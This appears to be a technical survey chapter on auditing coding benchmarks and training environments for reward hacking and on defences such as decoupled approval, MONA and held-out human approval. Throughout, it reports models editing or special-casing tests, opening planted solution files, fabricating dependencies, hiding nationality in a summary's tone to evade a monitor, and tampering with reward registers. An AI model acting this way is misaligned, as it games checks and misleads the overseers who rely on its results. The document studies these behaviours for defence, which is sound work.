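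A second clue was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the instruction. On one task, the strict tests rewarded memory of the published fix: they required a parameter that the instruction did not state, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the project's later release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks. It then audited that set too, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time an automated filter examined every task, along with its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, software agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task.

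| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 | 286 |
| Reason for review | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automated filter flagged them |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59% | 70%, 87% |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | 27%, 34% |

OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% for SWE-bench Pro lies between the last two shares. It therefore has a different denominator from the 59.4%, and comparing the two directly would wrongly suggest that the newer benchmark is cleaner. The 30% also depends on the filter, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

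The engineers' and agents' reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents named it in 4.1%.

### Comparing the instruction with the tests

Dan and colleagues, who repaired SWE-bench Pro, give the fullest account of how to do such a review. They first had a language model compare each instruction with the tests and the reference patch. Then they ran four agent setups on every task and had another model read the failures. It flagged a task if the tests had rejected a patch that fitted a reasonable reading of the instruction. This second step found 39 tasks that the first had missed.

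Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours ruling on every flag, citing the file and line for each decision. Their rule was that the instruction must state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but must not explain how the reference implements it. They rejected the flag on 45 of the 200 flagged tasks, most often because the instruction had been wrongly flagged as giving the solution away.

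In total, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the set. This share is not comparable to OpenAI's 30% estimate of broken tasks, because it includes 223 tasks whose only individual change was to files that control the grading, such as a script that had run a project's whole test suite when only a few tests counted. By the paper's categories, 403 of the 480 tasks had faults that could fail correct work, and only 56 had faults that made a task too easy or let incomplete work through.

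### Running solutions that are known to be wrong

Reading tests is a better way to find those that are too strict than those that are too weak. A reviewer can check whether the instruction includes what a strict test demands, but the fault in a weak test is a missing check. Running bad solutions finds weak tests more directly. At a minimum, the reference patch should pass and an empty patch should fail, as is true for all 642 tasks in the repaired SWE-bench Pro.

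Rajan asked a language model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. He sampled 100 of the repaired tasks and attacked each one twice, once with the tests visible and once without. A wrong patch passed in 23 tasks. He counted a patch as wrong only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. Dan and colleagues had found insufficient tests in 34 of the original 731 tasks, so their expert review appears to have missed many tasks with this flaw.

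The result depends on the attacker. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 got a wrong patch accepted on 22.4%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. Both models saw part of the reference patch, which a policy in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. These figures include any patch that behaved differently from the reference on some input, and some of those patches may be legitimate alternatives. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the 57.8% rate fell to 21.8%. An audit that reports such a rate should therefore name the attacker and define what counts as a wrong patch.

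An audit should also confirm that the bad solutions are bad. When Rajan withheld the reference patch, 28 of the 91 supposed exploits that passed were the reference fix. Fixing a small bug may be the shortest way to pass the tests.

### Checking what the agent can read or change

A sound test is no protection if the agent can look up the answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its training environments were audited before a large reinforcement learning run but still needed 305 fixes across 114 repositories during the run. Some public environments had left the correct fix in the project's version history, and one returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Internet access causes the same problem. Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied published solutions on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those successes held up.

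The agent may also be able to alter the environment where the grader runs. To prevent this, Dan and colleagues take only the agent's patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the task and grade it there. This exposed several runs in which the agent, unable to download a software component, had fabricated one outside its patch. These patches passed in the agent's workspace but failed in the fresh copy. Anything fabricated inside the patch would carry over to the fresh copy, so the patch also needs to be inspected.

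An auditor should search for exploits again after each repair. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that a single task often has several exploits, and that blocking one can leave the others open. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes running an exploit-finding agent over the environments in several rounds before training, then continuing to audit trajectories because a changing policy may find shortcuts that the agent missed.

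### Repairing or removing a task

If the instruction omits something the tests require, the auditor can add it. Dan and colleagues checked such edits by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, write a solution from the new instruction. They kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. They generally discarded tasks with faulty tests, because changing a test changes what the task measures. Automated repair is harder to get right. In the SWE-Gym audit, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit and a check that the added text did not reveal the solution.

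Tightening a weak test can make it reject correct solutions. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, and of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference patch. A second language model judged whether each new test blocked its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the code, and only 31 were right. *SWE-ABS* (2026) also strengthens tests, by generating plausible but wrong patches and then tests that reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS developers inspected all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found new tests tied to details of the reference patch in 53. The remedy takes little effort. Each new test can be run on the reference patch and on the exploit, and kept only if the reference patch passes and the exploit fails. If a correct alternative patch exists, it is worth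 running the test on that too.

### Making a pass impossible without cheating

These audits measure whether a grader can be fooled, not whether a given model will try to fool it. The latter is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a cheating pass can look like an honest one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by deliberately using tests that contradict the task's instructions, a fault OpenAI's reviewers had also found. An honest solution must fail such a test, so any pass violates the instructions.

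Zhong and colleagues started from 349 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to make two impossible versions of each task by changing its tests. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, so that a test requires, for example, 3 where the instruction implies 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a second one that requires a different answer for the same input. For the SWE-bench tasks, they removed any version that either the reference patch or an empty patch could pass.

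The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 49% of the conflicting tasks for o3 and about half for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models also wrote code that recognised a particular test or made comparisons succeed regardless of the answer.

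Cheating rates on ImpossibleBench depend heavily on the prompt and the model's access to the tests, so a rate measured under one setup may not hold under another. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, an explicit option to hand a faulty task to a human cut it from 54% to 9%, though the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks.

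### Planting opportunities that record their own use

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) left the tasks solvable and added forbidden shortcuts. They wrapped 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship, in a simulated file system with planted files. The software flags a run when the model uses one of the shortcuts, so no person or language model has to judge the trajectory.

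Twelve models played each game in five trajectories of three consecutive games. A trajectory counts as hacked if the model used a planted shortcut in any of the three games.

| Planted shortcut | Average hack rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| File containing the solution | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Bug in the game's rules | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
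| File revealing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| File that can change what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The average over all four types was 17.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate on one type and the highest on another, so a model's behaviour with one shortcut does not reliably predict its behaviour with another. In separate experiments with five models, harder games generally led to more hacking, and an explicit ban reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

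A flag proves that the model used the shortcut, but not that it meant to cheat. The Wordle prompt, for example, gave the model file tools and did not forbid reading other files. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity, but they also quote reasoning in which models describe their own actions as cheating.

### What planted opportunities leave unknown

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), a follow-up study, applied the method to 89 realistic computing tasks, each with an extra folder containing the solution and the tests. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of runs. A general request to avoid unintended shortcuts reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solution or test files reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of runs with no warning, in 59.8% with the general request,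 and still in 16.3% when told not to access them.

The study describes its rates as a lower bound because the software records only the planted shortcuts and misses any others the model finds. The bound applies only to the modified tasks, because the original tasks don't contain the planted shortcuts. Hacking on the original tasks could be rarer or more common than the measured rate.

Which models cheat most depends on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on two other tests of reward hacking, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. Each model cheated on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks, but none exceeded 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on the planted folders and least often on ImpossibleBench.

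The hacking rate on tasks with a planted fault estimates how often a model exploits one kind of fault when it is present and fairly easy to find. In the Wordle experiments, hacking was rarer when the solution file was deeper in the folders. Natural faults vary in how easy they are to find, and only an audit of the actual tasks can estimate how many there are. A team about to train on 5,000 coding tasks could use planted tests to learn whether its starting model tends to open a solution file, but it would still have to search those tasks for exposed solutions.

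## Making approval independent of the action

An audit before training can find a weak test or a mislabelled pair, but the agent may still tamper with the feedback later. Decoupled approval addresses this risk by having a person judge a separately drawn query action instead of the action taken.

### From approval to decoupled approval

Approval means a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, including its later consequences. An ordinary reward scores only what has just happened. If a car slows down to let another one merge, the reward for that moment falls, but a supervisor who thinks this will prevent a jam will approve. Since approval takes the future into account, the agent can use myopic optimisation, which means choosing the action with the highest expected approval at each step and ignoring all later scores.

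Uesato and colleagues built on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, in which feedback concerns a query action in the agent's current situation, and this action may differ from the one the agent takes. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues formalised the problem of false feedback in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). A sensor error or software bug can make the observed reward higher or lower than it should be, and the agent may come to prefer the places where the error is largest. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning does poorly with such errors, even under strong simplifying assumptions, and that richer data can sometimes solve the problem.

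Richer data help because an agent that gets feedback only about what it is doing never gets accurate feedback on tampering, since the tampering has already corrupted it. One remedy is to give feedback about randomly chosen situations, but many of those will be irrelevant to what the policy does. Uesato and colleagues kept Christiano's question about the current situation and specified that the query be drawn from the same policy as the action, but separately.

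They explain the purpose of the separate draw by comparison with a simpler design. In that design, the agent describes each action it proposes, and a supervisor scores the proposal before the agent acts. The action can't corrupt its own score because the score came first, but the agent has to wait for a person at every step. With decoupled approval, the supervisor can answer after the agent has acted, because the action doesn't affect which query the supervisor answers.

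### What the method assumes about tampering

Suppose the agent is in state $s$, takes action $a$, and thereby moves the world to state $s'$. It also sends the supervisor a query $k$, and the supervisor's true approval of that query is $\delta(s,k)$. The learning algorithm receives a recorded score $\tilde d$, which may be different:

$$\tilde d = c\big(s', k, \delta(s,k)\big)$$

The corruption function $c$ depends on $s'$ because the agent may have pressed a button or moved a sensor by the time the answer arrives.

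If $c$ could be anything, no algorithm could learn. For example, it might replace every answer with the same number. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that tampering shifts the answers to all queries equally:

$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}$$

The shift $c_{s'}$ can be large and can vary between states, but within a state it is the same for every query. For example, a button might add ten points to the next score regardless of what is being scored.

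In ordinary approval training, the human always rates the action taken, so $k = a$ and the recorded score is $\delta(s,a) + c_{s'}$. Training therefore favours the action with the highest sum of true approval and expected shift. It favours tampering if the expected shift from tampering is larger than the extra approval for honest work. Myopic optimisation alone doesn't prevent this, because the inflated score arrives in the same step.

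### The training rule and its proof

The policy-gradient version repeats five steps:

1. Observe the current state $s$.
2. Draw an action $a$ and a query $k$ from the policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$, independently of each other.
3. Carry out $a$, which leads to state $s'$.
4. Receive the recorded approval of the query, $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$.
5. Update the policy's parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.

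In the last step, $\alpha$ sets the size of the update and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes $k$ more probable. A high recorded score thus makes the query more likely in future. Setting $k = a$ in the second step gives ordinary approval training, so existing software needs only a small change.

To see what the rule does on average, substitute $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$ into the update:

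$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The shift $c_{s'}$ depends on the action and the gradient depends on the query. Because the algorithm drew them independently, the last term is a product of two averages, $\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] \cdot \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$. The average of the gradient is zero:

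$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The term therefore vanishes, leaving the expected update with clean feedback. Under ordinary approval, the shift and the gradient both depend on $a$, so the average of their product can't be split this way.

The supervisor only has to judge how well each queried action serves the task, and the proof does not require them to recognise tampering. This matters because penalising tampering requires people to anticipate every form of it.

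### An example with two actions

Suppose the agent can either work, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper, which has a true approval of 0. Taking the tampering action adds 10 to the recorded score. The policy is a softmax over two numbers called logits, one per action, and raising an action's logit makes that action more likely. Let $p$ be the probability of tampering. The gradient of $\log \pi$ with respect to the tampering logit is $1-p$ when the query is tampering and $-p$ when it is work.

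Under ordinary approval with $p = 0.5$, the agent is equally likely to work or tamper. If it works, the score is 1 and the push on the tampering logit is $1 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$. If it tampers, the score is 10 and the push is $10 \times 0.5 = +5$. The average push is $+2.25$, so training makes tampering more likely.

With decoupling there are four equally likely outcomes:

| Action taken | Query | Recorded score | Push on the tampering logit |
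|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |

The average push on the logit is $-0.25$, so training makes tampering less likely. Clean feedback gives the same average because it pushes the logit by $-0.5$ half the time and by 0 the other half. The ten extra points raise the logit when the query is tampering and lower it by the same amount when the query is work, so they cancel on average.

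The averages are equal, but individual updates vary far more under decoupling. In this example, the variance of the push is 0.0625 with clean feedback and about 13.8 with decoupled feedback, so estimating the average equally well takes about 220 times as many queries. Practical algorithms reduce the variance by subtracting a baseline from the score, but some of the noise from tampering remains.

In the same example, suppose tampering replaces every answer with the same number instead of shifting all answers equally. The updates from the tampered steps then cancel out, and those from the remaining steps still point the right way. At $p = 0.5$ the average push is $-0.125$, half the clean value, so learning slows down but does not turn towards tampering.

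A bonus that goes only to queries about tampering is more dangerous. The recorded score is then 10 when the agent tampers and the query is also tampering, and in every other case it is the true approval. The expected push becomes

$$p(1-p)(10p - 1)$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is $+1$, and it is positive whenever $p$ exceeds 0.1. Below 0.1 the agent seldom draws tampering as both action and query, so the ordinary preference for work outweighs the bonus. The threshold falls as the bonus grows. With a bonus of 1,000 instead of 10, training favours tampering once $p$ exceeds 0.001.

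Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and say that the equal-shift assumption is probably too strong for many real settings. They suggest, but do not prove, that a guarantee might still hold if self-aggrandising actions are unlikely enough. This example is consistent with that suggestion.

Approval is difficult to make independent of a language model's replies, because the supervisor has to read a query reply to judge it. A flattering or misleading reply can influence the supervisor even if the model never sends it to a user, so drawing a separate reply to send does not protect the supervisor's judgement of the query reply.

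### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Q-learning keeps a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the approval each action receives, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Drawing the action and the query independently is not enough to remove the incentive to tamper, because the estimates change during training. While the estimate for tampering is higher, the algorithm usually draws tampering as both the action and the query, so it updates the tampering estimate mostly when scores are inflated and the work estimate mostly when they are not. The two draws are independent at each step but correlated over the whole run, because both follow the same changing policy. An importance correction fixes this by dividing the size of each update by the probability of the query. A rare query then moves its estimate further, and on average inflated scores raise both estimates equally. The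 policy-gradient rule already contains this division, since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$.

Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on the same two-action problem, with random starting values. With the correction, the Q-values favoured work on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without it and none with ordinary approval. The policy-gradient version favoured work that often in 95 runs. In the other five, the starting policy was so unfavourable that it hardly ever took the work action.

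### The test in REALab

Most simulators store the reward where the agent can't reach it, so they can't show whether a training method encourages tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world without this protection. Feedback passes through registers, which are physical objects in the same space as the agent. In the experiments on decoupled approval, each register was a pair of blocks, and the distance between them encoded a number, so an agent could change the number by pushing or throwing a block.

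The main task was to collect apples in a fixed time. Small apples in a large room were worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door, which opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first.

The feedback in this experiment came from a neural network, not a human. Uesato and colleagues had trained the network beforehand on the same task, with secure access to the true rewards. For each query, the network estimated the reward that would follow, and the approval was that estimate minus the average over all actions. The network did not specifically check for tampering. It also gave feedback immediately at every step, which no person could do.

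The researchers measured tampering by comparing the value that the feedback function wrote to the register with the value the agent read from it. They counted an episode as tampered if the two ever differed by more than 10. This comparison required a protected copy of the original value, which decoupled training doesn't produce by itself.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
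| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Agent with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The return is the true reward collected per episode. The standard agent learned to move the blocks and collected almost no apples. A variant that was also penalized by a tampering detector learned to get past the detector. The agent in the last row had no incentive to tamper because its reward did not pass through the registers, so its 6% tampering rate serves as a baseline. It presumably disturbed blocks by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent had the same rate.

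Most of the improvement came from switching from standard training to ordinary approval, which cut tampering from 78% to 18%, but that switch changed both the feedback and how far ahead the agent optimises. Decoupling alone cut tampering from 18% to 6%, or from 26% to 12% with Q-learning. The ordinary approval agents gathered apples as intended and tampered when their path brought them close to a register. They had no incentive to seek one out, because myopic training gives no credit for reaching a place where tampering will later be possible.

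Each figure averages two training runs with different random seeds, each measured over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 points between seeds, except for the standard agents, whose rates differed by 20. The 12-point gap is therefore unlikely to be seed noise, but the difference in return between 13.4 and 13.7 is too small to interpret. The registers did not strictly satisfy the equal-shift assumption, so the result is some evidence that the method tolerates violations of it.

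### What the method asks of a human supervisor

Replacing the network with a person makes each of the remaining assumptions harder to meet.

The policy learns any mistakes in the approval, as with the supervisor who judged by average speed. This is one reason to keep some human approval out of training and use it as a check. A supervisor can also be wrong about how the agent will act afterwards. The network in REALab, for example, scored each action as if the agent would act optimally from then on. A supervisor who assumes expert driving will approve of a car merging into a tight gap that only an expert could handle, and the current policy may crash. Ideally, the approval should reflect what the current policy will do next, but then the supervisor has to keep revising it as the policy learns.

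Decoupling adds a difficulty because people must judge actions the agent didn't take. If the agent turns left and the query is about turning right, the supervisor never sees where turning right leads. Larger actions, such as "go to the far door", are easier to imagine than individual motor commands. Uesato and colleagues expect real uses of approval to rely on larger actions, but point out that one such action can contain a whole sequence of tampering. This strengthens the case for decoupling, since myopic optimisation can't discourage tampering that increases reward within a single action.

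Human feedback also takes a lot of time. The approval agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, though many experiments levelled off much earlier. At one query per step and one answer per second, a person working 8 hours a day for 250 days a year would need about 14 years to answer every query. Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based systems that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from under 15 minutes of human feedback. Those systems did not decouple the query from the action, so their results don't show how many answers decoupling would need.

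The theory also barely addresses generalisation. The convergence result for Q-learning covers agents that store a separate value for every state and action. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update in one state can change behaviour in another where nobody gave feedback. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether this could give an agent an incentive to tamper even if safeguards prevented tampering throughout training.

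### MONA: looking one step ahead

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the myopic part of the idea to language models. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent can obtain the reward only by combining at least two steps. For example, an agent could write a weak test and then a program that passes only because the test is weak.

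In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the second step also strengthens the first. MONA cuts this connection. At each step it chooses the policy that maximises

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. No later reward enters the sum. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful. An agent trained like this has no incentive to set up a future hack, even if the overseer would never have noticed it.

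Approval in MONA is for the action the agent takes, so it is not decoupled. The ordinary approval agent in REALab had nearly the same design, and it still tampered when it came across a register. Myopic training removes the incentive to prepare for tampering, but decoupling is needed when tampering is rewarded immediately.

### Three settings

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, giving both methods the same rewards in each. The first two settings used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on tasks with only two steps.

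In the coding setting, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting task, it tested an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Under MONA, the model earned less of the training reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests it never saw. The comparison covered ten seeds for each method. The starting point was unusual, because the prompts described the model as a "bad programmer" to leave it room to improve.

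In the loan setting, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

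The ordinarily trained agent scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. When applicants had identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant's expenses neutrally and an English applicant's with concern. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the change did not affect its performance. MONA did not pass the reward for the decision back to the summary step, so nothing encouraged a coded tone.

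In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so they rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone, so the monitor's penalty alone does not explain the hidden code. The researchers suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera with one box could push in both and collect two rewards. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. At one step, which is MONA, it did the intended task, and at longer horizons it learned to block the camera. In another experiment, they started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training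 removed the behaviour. This is evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, because a method that only kept the agent from discovering the trick could not have removed it.

When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, they could still find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, so a narrower range of horizons allowed it to succeed without hacking.

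### What MONA leaves possible

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the coding setting, the model could still write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. A flattering reply that wins a high rating is also a one-step hack. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, because approval of that action is part of its reward.

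The choice of step matters because if a whole software project counts as one step, nearly any hack fits inside it. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that people can evaluate accurately. In a version of Camera Dropbox where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it began to hack. Designers usually don't know how many steps an undiscovered hack would take, so they have to guess cautiously.

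The protection also fails if the approval depends on what happens after the action. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing each summary's reward on the result of passing it to a frozen copy of the decision-maker. The summary-writer quickly learned to sway that copy with its tone, and nationality affected decisions again. Asking better forecasters can cause the same problem. If traders in a prediction market noticed that the tone carried a code, they would correctly forecast a high reward, and an overseer who relied on their forecast would approve the summary without knowing why.

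There is also no proof that a MONA agent will never carry out a multi-step hack. The agent might take the first step because it earns approval for an unrelated reason, and then be in a position to complete the hack. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent is much less likely to find a harmful strategy by accident than by optimising for it.

These restrictions also limit what MONA can learn. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly gives the value of continuing as the expert would, and that it is optimal if the approval reflects an optimal policy. But an overseer can't approve of a good plan that no human understands. The paper gives the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol and which top players first took for a blunder. MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues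 advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring for reward hacking instead. They intended MONA for more capable systems whose hacks people may be unable to detect.

### A small follow-up with learned approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy already known to be correct, which a real project would not have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this approval with a learned version. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward.

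| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA researchers released, so they are not an independent replication. The last row comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, about 30 full-length episodes, whereas the original experiments used around a million steps. Heath acknowledges that an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack it. The zero may mean that learned approval prevented hacking, or only that the agent had learned very little.

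The classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from, so this version of learned approval loses MONA's main advantage, which is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack.

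## Comparing the reward with approval kept out of training

Held-out approval, which is never used as reward, can help a team notice a supervisor's mistakes, which decoupled approval and MONA can't correct. If reward keeps rising while held-out approval stalls or falls, the policy is probably earning reward for something the judges don't value.

### Running the check

Suppose a company uses a reward model to train a language model to answer customers' questions. Before training, the team sets aside 200 questions that it will never train on. During training, the team saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, every few hundred steps. Each checkpoint answers all 200 questions, and both the reward model and people judge the answers. They judge the same answers because, if the reward and the approval came from different sets of questions, a difference between the sets could look like reward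 hacking.

The judges need to know the task well enough to recognise a bad answer. They should not be the people whose preferences trained the reward model. If those people favoured a cheerful tone too much, the reward model has learned the same preference, and they would approve of the answers it rewards. Judges see the question, the answer and whatever they need to check it, such as the company's returns policy. If the model also takes actions, judges need the trajectory and its outcome as well as the model's final message.

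The judges don't see the reward, the checkpoint number or the team's suspicions. The team mixes answers from all checkpoints in random order, so that if a judge grows stricter during the week, this affects all of them. The blinding is imperfect because training often makes answers longer, and a judge may guess which ones came from later checkpoints. Comparing answers of similar length is a useful extra test.

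*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes in unusual detail how to manage human judges. The researchers hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts and first paid them to practise on a shared set. They kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before comparing two summaries, each person wrote down their interpretation of each one without having read the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could measure agreement.

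The researchers also watched for drift in the judges' standards. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from one fixed model and summaries that the posts' writers supplied. Since neither source changed, a shift in preference between them would have meant that the judges' standards had changed. The preference stayed roughly constant.

### What 200 judgements can show

Suppose the judges approve 124 of the 200 answers (62%) at one checkpoint and 102 (51%) at a later one, while the average reward rises. Approval has fallen by 11 points. If the judgements are independent, the standard error of that difference is

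$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200} + \frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

or 4.9 points. The fall is 2.2 standard errors, and a 95% interval for it runs from about 1 to 21 points. The team has reasonable evidence that approval fell, but little idea by how much.

With 50 judgements at each checkpoint, the same percentages would have told the team almost nothing:

| Judgements at each checkpoint | Standard error | 95% interval for the fall | Chance of detecting a true fall of 11 points |
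|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 points | −8 to 30 points | 20% |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 1 to 21 points | 61% |
| 315 | 3.9 points | 3 to 19 points | 80% |

A fall counts as detected here if the interval excludes zero. With 200 judgements, a team would still miss a true fall of this size about four times in ten. A team that collects only 50 and detects no fall has therefore not shown that approval held up.

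Since both checkpoints answered the same questions, the team can do better by comparing them question by question. Say that 40 answers went from approved to rejected and 18 went the other way. The net loss is still 22 answers, or 11 points, but the standard error is now

$$\frac{\sqrt{(40 + 18) - (40 - 18)^2/200}}{200} \approx 0.037$$

so the fall is almost three standard errors. Questions that every checkpoint answers well, or badly, no longer add noise.

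Disagreement among judges also makes a fall in approval look smaller than it is. In the summarisation study, two labellers comparing the same pair agreed about 73% of the time. If judges of the customer answers agreed that often, and all disagreement came from independent errors that were equally likely in both directions, each judge would be wrong about 16% of the time. A true fall of 16 points would then be measured as 11. Using several judges per answer helps: when Stiennon and colleagues took the majority label of three people, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

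### Choosing a model by its approval

Releasing the checkpoint where the approval curve peaks is sensible, but the score at the peak tends to overstate that checkpoint's true approval. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true approval of 55%, and the team judges 200 separate answers from each. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the highest of the ten will be about 5.4 points too high on average, and the team would report roughly 60% approval instead of 55%.

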